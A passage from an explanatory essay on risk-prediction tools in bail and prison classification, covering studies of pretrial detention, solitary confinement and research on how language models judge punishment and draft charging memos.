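*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) is the best-known attempt to deal with the problem. Using several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, they trained a model to predict missed court dates, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. To fill in the missing outcomes, they first assumed that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts.

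The researchers checked the results by using differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because researchers know how all 90 behaved, they can have the model pick the ten riskiest to detain, count the missed court dates among the remaining 80, and compare that with the strict judge's record, without guessing how detained people would have behaved. This check can show that a model would do better than a strict judge at choosing which additional defendants to detain, but not what would happen if a city released people whom even lenient judges detain.

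Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a city following the model could detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates, or have up to 24.7% fewer missed dates while detaining the same number of people. These estimates rely on the first method, so the detention figure is less certain than the figure for missed dates. Choosing between the two options is also a choice of norm, because a city could adopt the better forecast and still keep as many unconvicted people in jail as before.

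In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) object that even complete records would be out of date. Many places that adopt risk tools also begin to send text message reminders or limit cash bail, and people then miss court less often. A tool built on older records will exaggerate their risk, producing what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions". WisContext reports Koepke's example of Colorado, which changed its bail system in May 2013 but kept a tool based on data from before October 2012. Defendants then came to court more often than the tool predicted.

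Dane County had the same mismatch. Researchers finished developing the PSA in 2013, and the county offered text reminders to everyone it released from April 2017. Reminders may leave the ranking of defendants unchanged, so that someone who scores 5 is still riskier than someone who scores 3. But if a county chose cash bail for people who score 5 because it expected, say, 30% of them to miss court, and only 20% now do, the table is stricter than the county intended. Counties can correct this by checking scores against recent local records.

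### The Dane County trial

Dane County also tested whether the PSA helped. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a procedure like a coin flip determined in each case whether the commissioner received the printout, so the two groups of defendants were alike except by chance.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a risk score of 5 for new arrests, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. The printout did not significantly change any outcome the county cared about, including new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness. The police arrested 28% of defendants for a new crime when the commissioner had the printout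 and 27% when the commissioner did not.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The type of bail also seems to have affected few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, a low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same either way, so better bail decisions could have changed little.

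*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial to study how often the commissioner made mistakes. It counts cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person was arrested again. The first kind of mistake cannot be observed directly, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues also faced, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happens in each group. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released. If the commissioner safely releases 60 of every 100 people in one group and 57 in the other, the second group must contain three more unnecessary cash bails per 100, although no one can tell which cases they are.

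By this measure, the printout did not make the commissioner's decisions significantly better or worse. Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by about 5.6 percentage points, but the share of people given cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that always following the recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. The recommendations called for cash bail in over 36% of the cases without a printout. The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and had it choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner, and it did not clearly reduce mistaken releases. However, the commissioner had the advantage of reading the police affidavit and hearing both lawyers, and newer models might do better with the full file.

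The conclusion that the commissioner did better than the PSA depends partly on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is considered to be compared with a mistaken release. The data clearly favour the commissioner if it is at least 1.78 times as bad, and are inconclusive below that. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 1/100 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured following the PSA. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing missed court dates and new crime. It added that detention decisions made without the PSA may also be too severe.

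### How much risk justifies a month in jail

Megan Stevenson and the law professor Sandra Mayson tried to measure the harm of pretrial detention in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). They asked people whether they would rather spend a given time in jail or be the victim of a given crime. Respondents did not know whether they would be jailed or victimized, so they had to compare the two harms as if both could happen to them. They typically rated a few days in jail as bad as a robbery, and about a month as bad as a serious assault.

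Stevenson and Mayson argue that because the law forbids punishment before conviction, a court may not discount the harm to a detainee as deserved. Detention must therefore prevent more harm than it causes to everyone detained. This gives the corrected threshold for recidivism scores, p > 1/k, where p is the probability that the person would commit the crime if released and k is the harm of the crime divided by the harm of the detention. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, k is 1 for a month's detention. The threshold is then 100%, so a court would have to be certain that the person would otherwise commit a serious assault within the month. Detaining ten people for three months each to prevent one assault would do 30 times as much harm as it prevented.

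Someone who thinks a victim's suffering should count ten times as much as a detainee's would still need a 10% chance of a serious assault each month to justify detention. Hardly anyone is that dangerous. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report new arrests for violence in about 5% of the Dane County cases, over a period that often lasted longer than a month.

At the values Lewis and Usmani used, a murder is about 175 times as bad as an assault, so a 0.6% chance of preventing a murder would justify a month in jail. The people Berk's model flagged in Philadelphia were charged with murder or attempted murder at a rate of about 0.26% a month. Because some murders go unsolved, the true rate may be near the 0.6% threshold. These people were on probation or parole, not awaiting trial, but the comparison suggests that the survey's answers could justify detention for a small group at most.

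Many people who answer surveys like this one have never been in jail and may imagine it as worse than it is. They may also underestimate how long the effects of an assault last. Even so, their answers would have to be wrong by a large factor to justify the rates at which American courts now detain people.

### The effects of detention on the accused

Some harms of detention last beyond the time in jail. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who happened to get lenient or strict bail judges. For people whose release depended on the judge, release within three days lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer pleaded guilty. It raised the chance of having a formal job three or four years later by about nine points.

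Pretrial detention gives people a reason to plead guilty, even if they are innocent. Someone who has spent 30 days in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home today by pleading guilty and accepting a sentence of time served. Contesting the charge might mean another two months in jail. The conviction then raises that person's PSA scores at the next arrest, since prior convictions add points on both scales.

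Release also raised the chance of missing court by about 16 percentage points, and more of the released defendants were arrested again before their cases ended. After their cases ended, they were arrested less often than defendants who had been detained, so release had little net effect on arrests. Detention appears to delay crime more than it prevents it, at least for defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release.

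### The public, the victims and bail reform

A victim of a crime during those months can reasonably reply that less crime against other people two years later does not make up for it. Judges take this objection seriously too. Nicholas McNamara, a judge in Dane County, told WisContext about the first time he released a man for being too poor to pay and having been in jail too long. Eight hours later the man stabbed his brother. An advocate for victims might also object to Armstrong's release without conditions, since the formula did not include whether his fiancée was afraid of him.

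These objections support detaining some people, but they give little support to cash bail, because a dangerous person with money can pay it. New Jersey almost abolished cash bail in January 2017. Judges there use the PSA and can detain a person without bail after a hearing. WisContext reports that the state's pretrial jail population fell by 43.9% between December 2015 and December 2018, though Koepke points out that it was already falling before the reform. The state's courts compared defendants from 2014 and 2017. The share charged with a new serious crime before their cases ended rose from 12.7% to 13.7%, and the rate of appearance in court fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. Both results are worse, but the differences are small for a change of that size.

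Illinois ended cash bail entirely in September 2023. Judges may consult a risk tool but may not detain anyone based on its score alone. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that after a year, jail populations had fallen by about 14% in Chicago and other urban areas and by about 25% in rural ones. Courts issued warrants for missed appearances in 15% of cases, down from 17% before the change. Reported crime also fell, but it was falling in most of the country, so the drop can't be attributed to the reform. A before-and-after comparison could also miss a small rise in crime by released defendants.

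The reform in Harris County, Texas, covered only misdemeanours. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*, courts there once detained over 60% of people arrested for misdemeanours until their cases ended, and now detain about 10%.

Illinois and Philadelphia both reduced detention without relying on a risk score, and Philadelphia's jail population fell by more than 30%. Dane County added a score but kept its bail law, and defendants there spent about as many days in jail as before. The rules about whom courts may detain therefore seem to affect detention more than the quality of the forecast does.

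### Models trained on bail rulings

In 2025, two groups of researchers in India built models that predict the judge's ruling instead of the defendant's behaviour. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) write in *IBPS* that more than 75% of India's prisoners are awaiting trial. The median time from arrest to the bail ruling was 100 days in the cases they studied that recorded both dates.

Srivastava and colleagues collected 150,430 bail rulings from five High Courts and used them to train phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft. Before this training, the model predicted the outcome correctly in 47% of test cases. Its accuracy rose to 65% after training on case facts and rulings, and to 79% when the training also included the text of the relevant laws. But the courts had granted 76.7% of ordinary bail applications and 72.9% of those made before arrest, so a program that always predicted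 "granted" would be right about 74% of the time on cases with the same mix. The researchers acknowledge that the surplus of granted applications may skew what the model learns.

*Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that accept both text and images. It paired the facts of Indian cases with unrelated photographs of American prisoners to test whether faces affected the models' answers. The race and sex of the person pictured made little difference, but models that had not been trained on past rulings often refused bail where Indian judges had granted it, and they rated their own confidence as high in about 68% of these refusals. Their accuracy ranged from 42% to 58%. The published error rates imply that judges had granted bail in about 63% of the cases, so each of these models did worse than a program that always granted bail. Training on past rulings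 and supplying similar cases raised the best model's accuracy to 76%.

Learning the courts' norm made the models more lenient in these tests, but the same training would make them stricter in a country whose judges refuse most bail applications. Neither training set includes what people did after release, so the models cannot learn which refusals were unnecessary. The Indian courts granted bail to 74.6% of applicants without a criminal record and 50.8% of those with one, and a model trained on their rulings will tend to reproduce that gap.

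Speed is a better argument for such models than accuracy. If a model matched the High Courts' rulings exactly but helped judges reach them within a week, the courts would release the same share of applicants, and many of those released would get home three months sooner.

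## Solitary confinement and the scoring of prisoners

People usually get another score when they arrive in prison. Staff use it to choose a security level, which affects how freely prisoners can move, whom they meet and which jobs or classes they can join.

### From points to a security level

Most American prison systems set a prisoner's security level by adding up points on a form. A serious offence, a long sentence or an earlier escape adds points, and so does being young, because younger prisoners break the rules more often. At later reviews, recent misconduct reports carry more weight. Chen and Shapiro (2006) describe the federal version, in which officials score every prisoner before the sentence starts and choose a security level based on where the score falls.

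Staff can usually override the result. They might raise the security level of a low-scoring prisoner who has threatened an officer, or lower it for a high-scoring prisoner who is frail. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) describes a digital service in England and Wales that suggests a security category, which staff review and can change.

When a prisoner's security score counts the length of his sentence, sentencing norms can affect where he is held. Suppose a form with invented numbers gives the man sentenced to 20 years for his third burglary 3 points for the offence, 3 for his record and 4 for the length of his sentence. If high security starts at 10 points, he goes to a high-security prison. In a state where courts give ten years for the same crime, he might get only 2 points for the sentence and go to medium security. This can happen even if nobody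 at the prison believes that 20 years was right. Someone with 20 years to serve does have more to gain from escaping, which is a reason to count sentence length, but a long sentence is a weaker reason to expect him to attack anyone.

### How high security can lead to isolation

A high security level differs from solitary confinement. The Montana Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification System* does not count people in administrative segregation (a common official name for long-term isolation) as part of the general population. Michigan's general population has four security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. A Level V prisoner may have a single cell and move around less than others, but can still join some programmes.

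The Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification* nevertheless lists segregation as the most restrictive level of custody. Under the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Segregation Standards* (2019), prisoners in segregation normally get at least one hour of exercise outside the cell five days a week, as well as three showers and one 15-minute phone call a week. Those in administrative segregation may also get some education, but never in a group.

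When an officer writes a report accusing a prisoner of serious misconduct, an administrative law judge hears the case. A judge who finds the prisoner guilty can order a fixed period in a segregation cell. A committee of prison staff can also put the prisoner in administrative segregation without a second hearing, and the prisoner keeps that classification until staff change it.

The committee can also isolate someone without a misconduct finding, for example for posing "a serious threat to the physical safety of staff or other prisoners". In those cases, a judge decides whether the alleged facts are probably true, and the committee decides whether they justify segregation. *Director's Office Memorandum 2022* (Washington, 2021) required senior officials to approve the committee's decisions at three prisons.

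Staff watch prisoners at a high security level more closely and house them with people who have worse records. These prisoners are therefore more likely to get into fights, and officers are more likely to see them break a rule. The resulting report can lead to segregation and counts against the prisoner at the next review. A violence score could start this sequence by raising someone's security level. A committee might also cite the score as evidence of a serious threat. The hearing gives some protection against this, because a probability of future violence is not a fact about what the prisoner has done.

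### Michigan's pilot

Michigan planned to start testing a new classification tool in some of its men's prisons on December 1, 2026. The tool predicts prisoners' risk of future violence, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, which reprints the state's announcement. The state developed the tool with Recidiviz, a non-profit that supplies software to criminal justice agencies in 19 states. Staff now enter information at scheduled reviews, but the new tool will use data that the state can analyse continuously. The corrections department expects it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, and will decide after the pilot whether to use it more widely among the state's roughly 32,000 prisoners.

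Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain how the state calculated the 30%. The announcement also does not disclose what information the tool uses, whether staff can override the result or how the department will check for bias. It does not call the tool AI. Recidiviz says it uses AI in its wider range of products, but it is unclear how much, if any, goes into Michigan's scores.

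What a 30% gain means depends on how the state calculated it. One common measure of accuracy is how often a tool gives a higher score to a prisoner who later becomes violent than to one who does not. Guessing achieves 50%. If the old form achieved 65%, a 30% gain on that figure would bring it to 84.5%, which would be outstanding. If the 30% applied only to the old form's 15-point improvement over guessing, the new figure would be 69.5%, which would be modest.

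As with bail forecasts, even a real gain in accuracy would not determine how many people the state keeps in high security. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent next year, and the state uses the old form to place 200 people in high security, including 50 of the 100. With a better tool, the state might fill the same 200 places with 65 of the violent prisoners and 135 people who would have harmed nobody. Or it could keep the number of violent prisoners in high security at 50 and need only about 154 places, so about 46 people could move to a lower level.

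*Michigan Department of Corrections to add over 800 high-security beds* (Dailey, 2026) reports that the state plans to add 870 beds, equal to almost 3% of its prisoners. Over 400 of them will be in new units for Level IV and "Level V/Segregation". The officers' union says the state already has more high-security prisoners than places for them, so the expansion does not prove that the new tool will raise anyone's level. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* describes a product that finds prisoners whose current score may qualify them for a lower level and tracks how often staff override the scores. Michigan has not said whether its version will do either.

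Britain's Ministry of Justice is developing a similar AI tool, announced in July 2025, that uses factors such as a prisoner's age and past violence in custody to help officers judge the threat on a wing. The ministry said that officers could then step in or move prisoners before violence broke out. Whether the tool leads to more isolation depends on where officers move prisoners.

### What the records of violence leave out

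To predict violence, developers need a record of who has been violent, and prisons mostly have officers' reports. These reports omit assaults that officers never learn about, and some may describe illness as misconduct. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) notes that staff may mistake psychiatric symptoms for deliberate disobedience. Combining five studies, it finds that the odds of isolation as a punishment were 23% higher for prisoners with a mental disorder than for others, and 66% higher for those with a personality disorder. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in behaviour, since only three of the studies accounted for what the prisoners had done.

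The records also reflect where prisoners lived. *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct* (Gwinn, Harer and Langan, 2025) compared people serving their first federal prison term whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off for a higher security level. The two groups were nearly alike, but the people sent to the higher level committed more violent misconduct. If the same man has a 10% chance of violence in medium security and a 15% chance in high security, a tool that isn't adjusted for this difference will rate him as 50% more dangerous because of where the prison put him, and his next score may keep him there. Developers could correct for this by estimating the effect of each level, as the paper did, and removing it from the score.

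Isolation can distort the records in the opposite direction. A man who spends 23 hours a day alone has little opportunity to assault anyone, so a clean record may mean that he has changed or only that he was alone. A tool that counts the record in his favour could help him leave segregation, but staff who attribute his clean record to isolation will want to keep him there.

The target omits the harm that isolation does to the prisoner. If a man stops fighting after a month alone but starts cutting himself, a tool that predicts only violence toward others will score him as improved. Such a tool applies a norm that counts safety from assault but not the damage done by isolation, even if none of its developers holds that view.

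A forecast need not include the harm of isolation if the committee weighs that harm separately. The committee could set a higher threshold for more damaging conditions, much as a parole board can choose a cost ratio. But it would need to know how much harm isolation does, and that information is in medical files and death records, not misconduct reports.

### An experiment with security levels

Michigan's administrative code requires staff to choose the least restrictive level consistent with safety and other needs. A violence score alone cannot identify that level, because staff need to know how the same person would behave at different levels. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in California. Richard Berk, who later built the Philadelphia forecasts, helped collect its data. Camp and Gaes (2005), in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*, studied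 561 men from the experiment, all with scores that put them at the same risk of misconduct. The experiment had randomly assigned them to either a Level III prison, as their scores prescribed, or a less restrictive Level I prison. The share of men who committed misconduct did not differ significantly between the two.

Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, found that the men sent to Level III prisons were more likely to return to prison after release than those sent to Level I. Gaes and Camp suggest that prisons inadvertently raise this risk by grouping high-risk people together. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a correct risk score justifies the level attached to it, because the two groups had the same scores and only the prisons differed.

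The experiment does not show that California could have sent everyone to Level I. The men in the experiment lived there among lower-risk prisoners, and the prisons would have changed if all the high-risk men had joined them. The experiment also does not cover solitary confinement, since Level III is an ordinary security level. Chen and Shapiro compared federal prisoners just above and below a cut-off and also found no sign that higher security reduced reoffending.

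### The effects of isolation

The most disputed study of isolation is *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), conducted in Colorado. O'Keefe and colleagues expected prisoners to deteriorate in segregation, and those with mental illness to deteriorate faster. For a year, they gave psychological tests about every three months to men in segregation, similar men returned to the general prison population, and men in a psychiatric prison. The men in segregation had more symptoms than the general public, but so did most of the comparison groups. Symptoms eased in every group, mostly between the first two tests, and mentally ill men in segregation did not deteriorate faster than the others.

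Critics objected to the comparison. In *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a commentary on the study, they asked whether isolation had already harmed the men before the research began and whether the groups had been mixed. Many of the men had waited an average of about three months in punishment cells for a place in long-term segregation, and they were first tested about 30 days after entering it. If they were at their worst at that first test, some improvement would be likely even in a harmful environment. Some men also moved between segregation and the general population during the year.

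Critics also doubted that prisoners would report their symptoms honestly on paper. O'Keefe, in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study*, answers that the men reported plenty of distress and that interviews depend on self-reports too. But she advises against applying the findings to harsher prisons, because segregation in Colorado included treatment programmes and prisoners could earn televisions and more family visits. She also rejects the idea that the study endorses long isolation. The study is good evidence that men in fairly mild isolation do not all decline rapidly over a year, but it does not show that isolation is harmless.

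An early meta-analysis combined several studies and found small to moderate effects on anxiety and general health but none on mood, psychosis or self-harm. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, point out that the Colorado study supplied about half to two-thirds of that meta-analysis's estimates of psychological symptoms. In their own analysis, they gave the Colorado study the same weight as the others and used only its first three months of results. Across five studies with 4,517 prisoners, isolation was associated with an increase in symptoms of 0.45 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has worse symptoms than about 67% of prisoners in the general population.

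Isolation may not have caused the whole average difference, because prisons isolate people who are already unwell. However, the effect grew to 0.51 when Luigi and colleagues removed a study made up entirely of people with mental illness. Giguère and colleagues cite a study of more than 134,000 people in New York City's jails in which isolation as a punishment was the strongest predictor of self-harm, with odds about ten times as high. But people in greater distress may also be more likely to break the rules that lead to isolation.

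Harm may continue after release. Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*, followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina's prisons between 2000 and 2015. In the year after release, those who had spent time in isolation were 24% more likely to die than those who had not, 78% more likely to die by suicide and 54% more likely to die by homicide. These estimates are adjusted for age, criminal record, mental health treatment and other recorded differences.

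Without those adjustments, the death rates are about 7.2 and 6.6 per 1,000 people a year, a gap of 9%. The isolated group was younger, so adjusting for age should widen the gap, but the adjusted result depends on how well the researchers measured the differences between the groups. Luigi and colleagues combined the North Carolina results with a Danish study that also found more deaths, and estimated 52% higher odds of death, with a margin of error that just included no increase. The evidence that isolation worsens mental health is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes deaths after release, though both suggest harm.

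### The 15-day limit and the safety of staff

Besides setting the 15-day limit, the Mandela Rules forbid indefinite solitary confinement. Even within the limit, they require it to be as short as possible and subject to independent review. Prisons may not impose it because of a person's sentence, or on people whose mental or physical disabilities it would make worse. The rules are not a binding treaty. The Colorado prisoners stayed in segregation for two years on average, nearly 50 times the limit.

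The North Carolina data show no sudden change at two weeks. The risk of death in the year after release was 17% higher for people isolated for up to 14 days and 34% higher for those isolated for longer. For suicide, the increases were 72% and 81%, hardly a difference given the small number of suicides. A 15-day limit would rule out much of the longest isolation. But these figures don't show that a 14-day stay is safe, so a tool that only kept stays below the limit could still expose many people to harm.

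Staff have good reasons to want some prisoners kept apart. CBS News (2026) reports that assaults on Michigan prison employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners from 481 to 527. Byron Osborn, president of the officers' union, told Dailey that most of the assaults the union reports would not happen if the attackers were in single cells at Level V. This argument from incapacitation is strong for someone who has repeatedly attacked cellmates, because another prisoner should not have to share a cell with him to spare him the harm of living alone.

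The wider claim that isolation makes prisons safer has less support. Luigi and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not reduce misconduct, and a few that suggest it increased it. Officers can also keep a violent man away from potential victims without solitary confinement, by giving him a single cell and still allowing him visits, treatment and supervised time with people he is unlikely to attack. This takes staff, and one of the two Michigan prisons due to get a new high-security unit already has about 14.5% of its posts vacant. Citizens for Prison Reform, which campaigns for Michigan prisoners, asks what the state is doing about the causes of violence, including shortages of staff, programmes and mental health services. The officers agree that there are too few staff, and a better forecast would not fix that.

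### *Ewert v. Canada*

A score can also be less accurate for some groups of prisoners than for others. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used. Their results could affect a prisoner's security level and chance of parole. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

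In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information about prisoners. The service had known about concerns with its assessment tools since 2000 but kept using them without doing the research needed to address those concerns. The court put the burden of checking the tools on the prison service, which had the data, so a prisoner did not have to prove that a score was wrong. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

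American courts are not bound by the ruling, but prison systems can do the same checks voluntarily. New Mexico, for example, commissioned the *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) to examine its own scoring. A thorough check would compare predicted and recorded misconduct separately for each group. But if officers write up Indigenous prisoners more often for the same behaviour, a biased tool can pass this check, because its predictions will match the biased reports. The check would therefore have to include evidence that does not depend on officers' reports, such as injuries recorded by medical staff. Adding data on self-harm and psychiatric admissions would also let a prison see how its security levels affect the people it places in them.

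## What language models say about punishment and what they recommend in cases

Unlike a prison's violence score, a language model can give an opinion on a punishment such as solitary confinement in one conversation and recommend that punishment in another, so researchers can compare the two. Current models usually oppose the death penalty when asked about it in general. In particular cases, several models have been more likely than people to predict new crimes or to punish, and one older model leaned heavily towards prosecution. But most of the evidence about opinions comes from different models than the evidence about cases, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

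### Opinions on execution and life imprisonment

*Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, with questions in four languages. It scored the answers from −1 for a consistent no to 1 for a consistent yes. On whether it is better to have the death penalty, Gemini scored −1 in every language, while GPT-4o mini scored −1 in English and Spanish, −0.9 in French and −0.6 in Japanese. GPT-4o mini's answers in Japanese were mostly against the death penalty, but their lower consistency may reflect some local opinion, since Japan still executes people.

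The researchers then presented the opposite view to see whether the answers would change. GPT-4o mini reversed its English answer on whether the law should limit gaming at home, but neither model moved towards approving of the death penalty in any language. Answers about other punishments were less stable. Both models answered that the law should punish assisted suicide when asked in Japanese, and that it should not when asked in English.

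Most Americans disagree with the models about executions. In a July 2026 survey of 3,554 adults, Pew Research Center found that 30% strongly favoured the death penalty for murder and another 36% somewhat favoured it (*Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder*, 2026). The models' opposition therefore does not simply repeat the majority view in the United States, where OpenAI and Google are based.

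Informal polls of newer models have had similar results. Opper runs a web feature called AI Roundtable, in which several models vote on a question and explain their votes. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 all voted against the death penalty. Their reasons included the risk of executing innocent people, unequal treatment by race and wealth, and the failure of executions to deter crime better than life imprisonment.

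The answers that rejected execution often defended life imprisonment as the alternative, because it protects the public and makes it possible to correct a mistaken conviction. In another informal poll by Opper, one answer made a similar case for life without parole. When Opper had six models vote on whether execution or life imprisonment was crueller, four chose execution. Grok 4.20 disagreed, because life imprisonment means decades of isolation with no hope of release. One of the four that chose execution described life imprisonment as harsh but broadly accepted.

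Someone can think life imprisonment is crueller than execution and still oppose execution, for example because a court can free a wrongly convicted prisoner but cannot undo an execution. An answer to Opper from Claude Haiku 4.5 made roughly the same argument, that cruelty could not be the only concern. The appeal to broad acceptance is weaker. In 1950, when most countries still had the death penalty, it would have supported executions. If a model's answers rely on broad acceptance, they will favour whichever severe punishment is common at the time.

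These polls record one answer per model to one wording of the question, which is too little to show a settled view. The question is also about execution, which makes life imprisonment look merciful by comparison. A model that picks life without parole over execution might still rate it too harsh for a 19-year-old man, or pick a sentence with a chance of parole over it. Researchers seem to have published almost nothing on how current models answer direct questions about life without parole, solitary confinement or prison conditions.

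*IssueBench* (2025) tests whether a model takes a consistent side when people ask it for help with writing. Its 2,490,576 prompts combine 212 political issues, three ways of framing each and 3,916 templates based on real requests. In tests of eight models, prompts could steer the models to either side on most issues, but strong default stances were harder to overcome. Researchers could use the same templates to test whether models' essays, letters and speeches about solitary confinement lean one way.

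### Charging memos from 20 police reports

A prosecutor who receives a police report can charge the person, drop the case or refer it to a diversion programme, such as drug treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Companies now sell AI tools that draft charges and memos for this decision, and some prosecutors' offices report using AI for charging documents. The offences are often minor, but a charge can put someone in jail before trial.

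Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested what such a tool might write. They took 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting, petty theft and drug offences from Seattle, Buffalo and Oklahoma City. They made 30 copies of each, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among white men, and stated the suspect's race. They also made a second version of each report with an added legal flaw. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo every version 30 times with each of four prompts, which produced 144,000 memos.

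Two of the prompts were written as if from a prosecutor and two as if from a defence lawyer, with a short and a detailed version for each role. The detailed prosecutor prompt asked for a legal analysis, a recommendation and a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 meant dropping the case or sending the person to diversion, 50 meant a perfectly balanced case, and above 50 meant filing charges. The prompt also listed reasons for not charging, such as weak evidence or limited resources. The short prompts asked for a score out of 10, which is converted to the 100-point scale in the results.

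Pulvino and colleagues sorted the planted flaws by severity. Eight reports had a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency that left the main evidence intact. Four had a moderate flaw, which might make some evidence unreliable or inadmissible. The other eight had a severe flaw, such as a constitutional violation by the police or a fact that undermined the whole case.

Each average score in the table is a sum of the statistical model's published coefficients. With a severe flaw, for example, the sum is 73.86 − 35.23 = 38.63 for the detailed defence prompt and 73.86 + 6.62 − 35.23 + 3.49 = 48.74 for the detailed prosecutor prompt. The figures are for Black suspects, and those for white suspects are less than half a point higher.

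| Planted flaw | Detailed, defence | Detailed, prosecutor | Short, defence | Short, prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| Minor | 69.9 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| Moderate | 68.1 | 74.3 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Severe | **38.6** | **48.7** | 69.5 | 60.2 |

The score falls below 50 only when the prompt is detailed and the flaw is severe. Even then, the prosecutor's average is so close to 50 that it is barely a recommendation to drop the case. An average near 50 could also result from very high scores for some of the flawed reports and very low scores for others.

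In their abstract, Pulvino and colleagues write that the model systematically recommends prosecution, even from a defence perspective, with minimal evidence or after clear constitutional violations. This overstates the results from the detailed prompts, where a severe flaw cut scores by more than 30 points. The claim fits the short prompts better, although those prompts did not specify that 5 out of 10 was the dividing line. In their conclusion, by contrast, they write that the model consistently recommended diversion or dismissal when the flaw was severe enough to warrant it, which is not true of the short prompts.

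The small effect of minor flaws is acceptable because the researchers defined them as flaws that left the main evidence intact. The small effect of moderate flaws is more troubling. These flaws might have given a jury reasonable doubt, yet they lowered the score by about six points with the detailed prompts and by less than three with the short ones. With the detailed prompts, the memos often mentioned a legal problem but still came with a high score.

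The defence results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do, so the scores are predictions rather than recommendations. A score of 74 may be a good forecast, since all the reports described arrests and prosecutors charge many people after an arrest. No human prosecutors scored the same reports, so the experiment cannot show whether the model was harsher than they would have been.

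Some of the memos misread the facts. One defence memo in a drug case predicted prosecution even though it acknowledged that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. A memo in a shoplifting case ignored a statement that the suspects had paid. It said their defence was weakened because they had hidden the goods and walked past the last till without paying.

Pulvino and colleagues also searched the memos for words linked to themes such as public safety and rehabilitation. With the detailed prompts, more than 40% of the prosecutor memos and 20% of the defence memos referred to public safety, although the reports gave no criminal history and described no violence. But the search words for public safety included "order", "serious" and "violate", which lawyers often use for other purposes. The words for rehabilitation included "diversion" and "program", both of which appear in the detailed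 prosecutor prompt. The scores are therefore better evidence than the word counts.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was a leading model when the researchers ran the tests, but it is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment with a current one. Newer models read documents much more accurately and would probably notice that a suspect had paid. Better reading would not necessarily change the high scores for reports with no planted flaw, because choosing charges over diversion for a first shoplifting offence is a policy choice, not a reading error. Some American counties elect prosecutors who promise more diversion, but the prosecutor prompts did not describe any such local policy. An office that used a similar prompt could end up following the model's default instead of its own policy.

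### Forecasts of new crimes

Models can also lean towards harshness when they are asked only to predict reoffending. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the person's age, sex, charge and record, and the model had to answer yes or no to whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Earlier researchers had asked members of the public the same question, and the defendants also had scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool.

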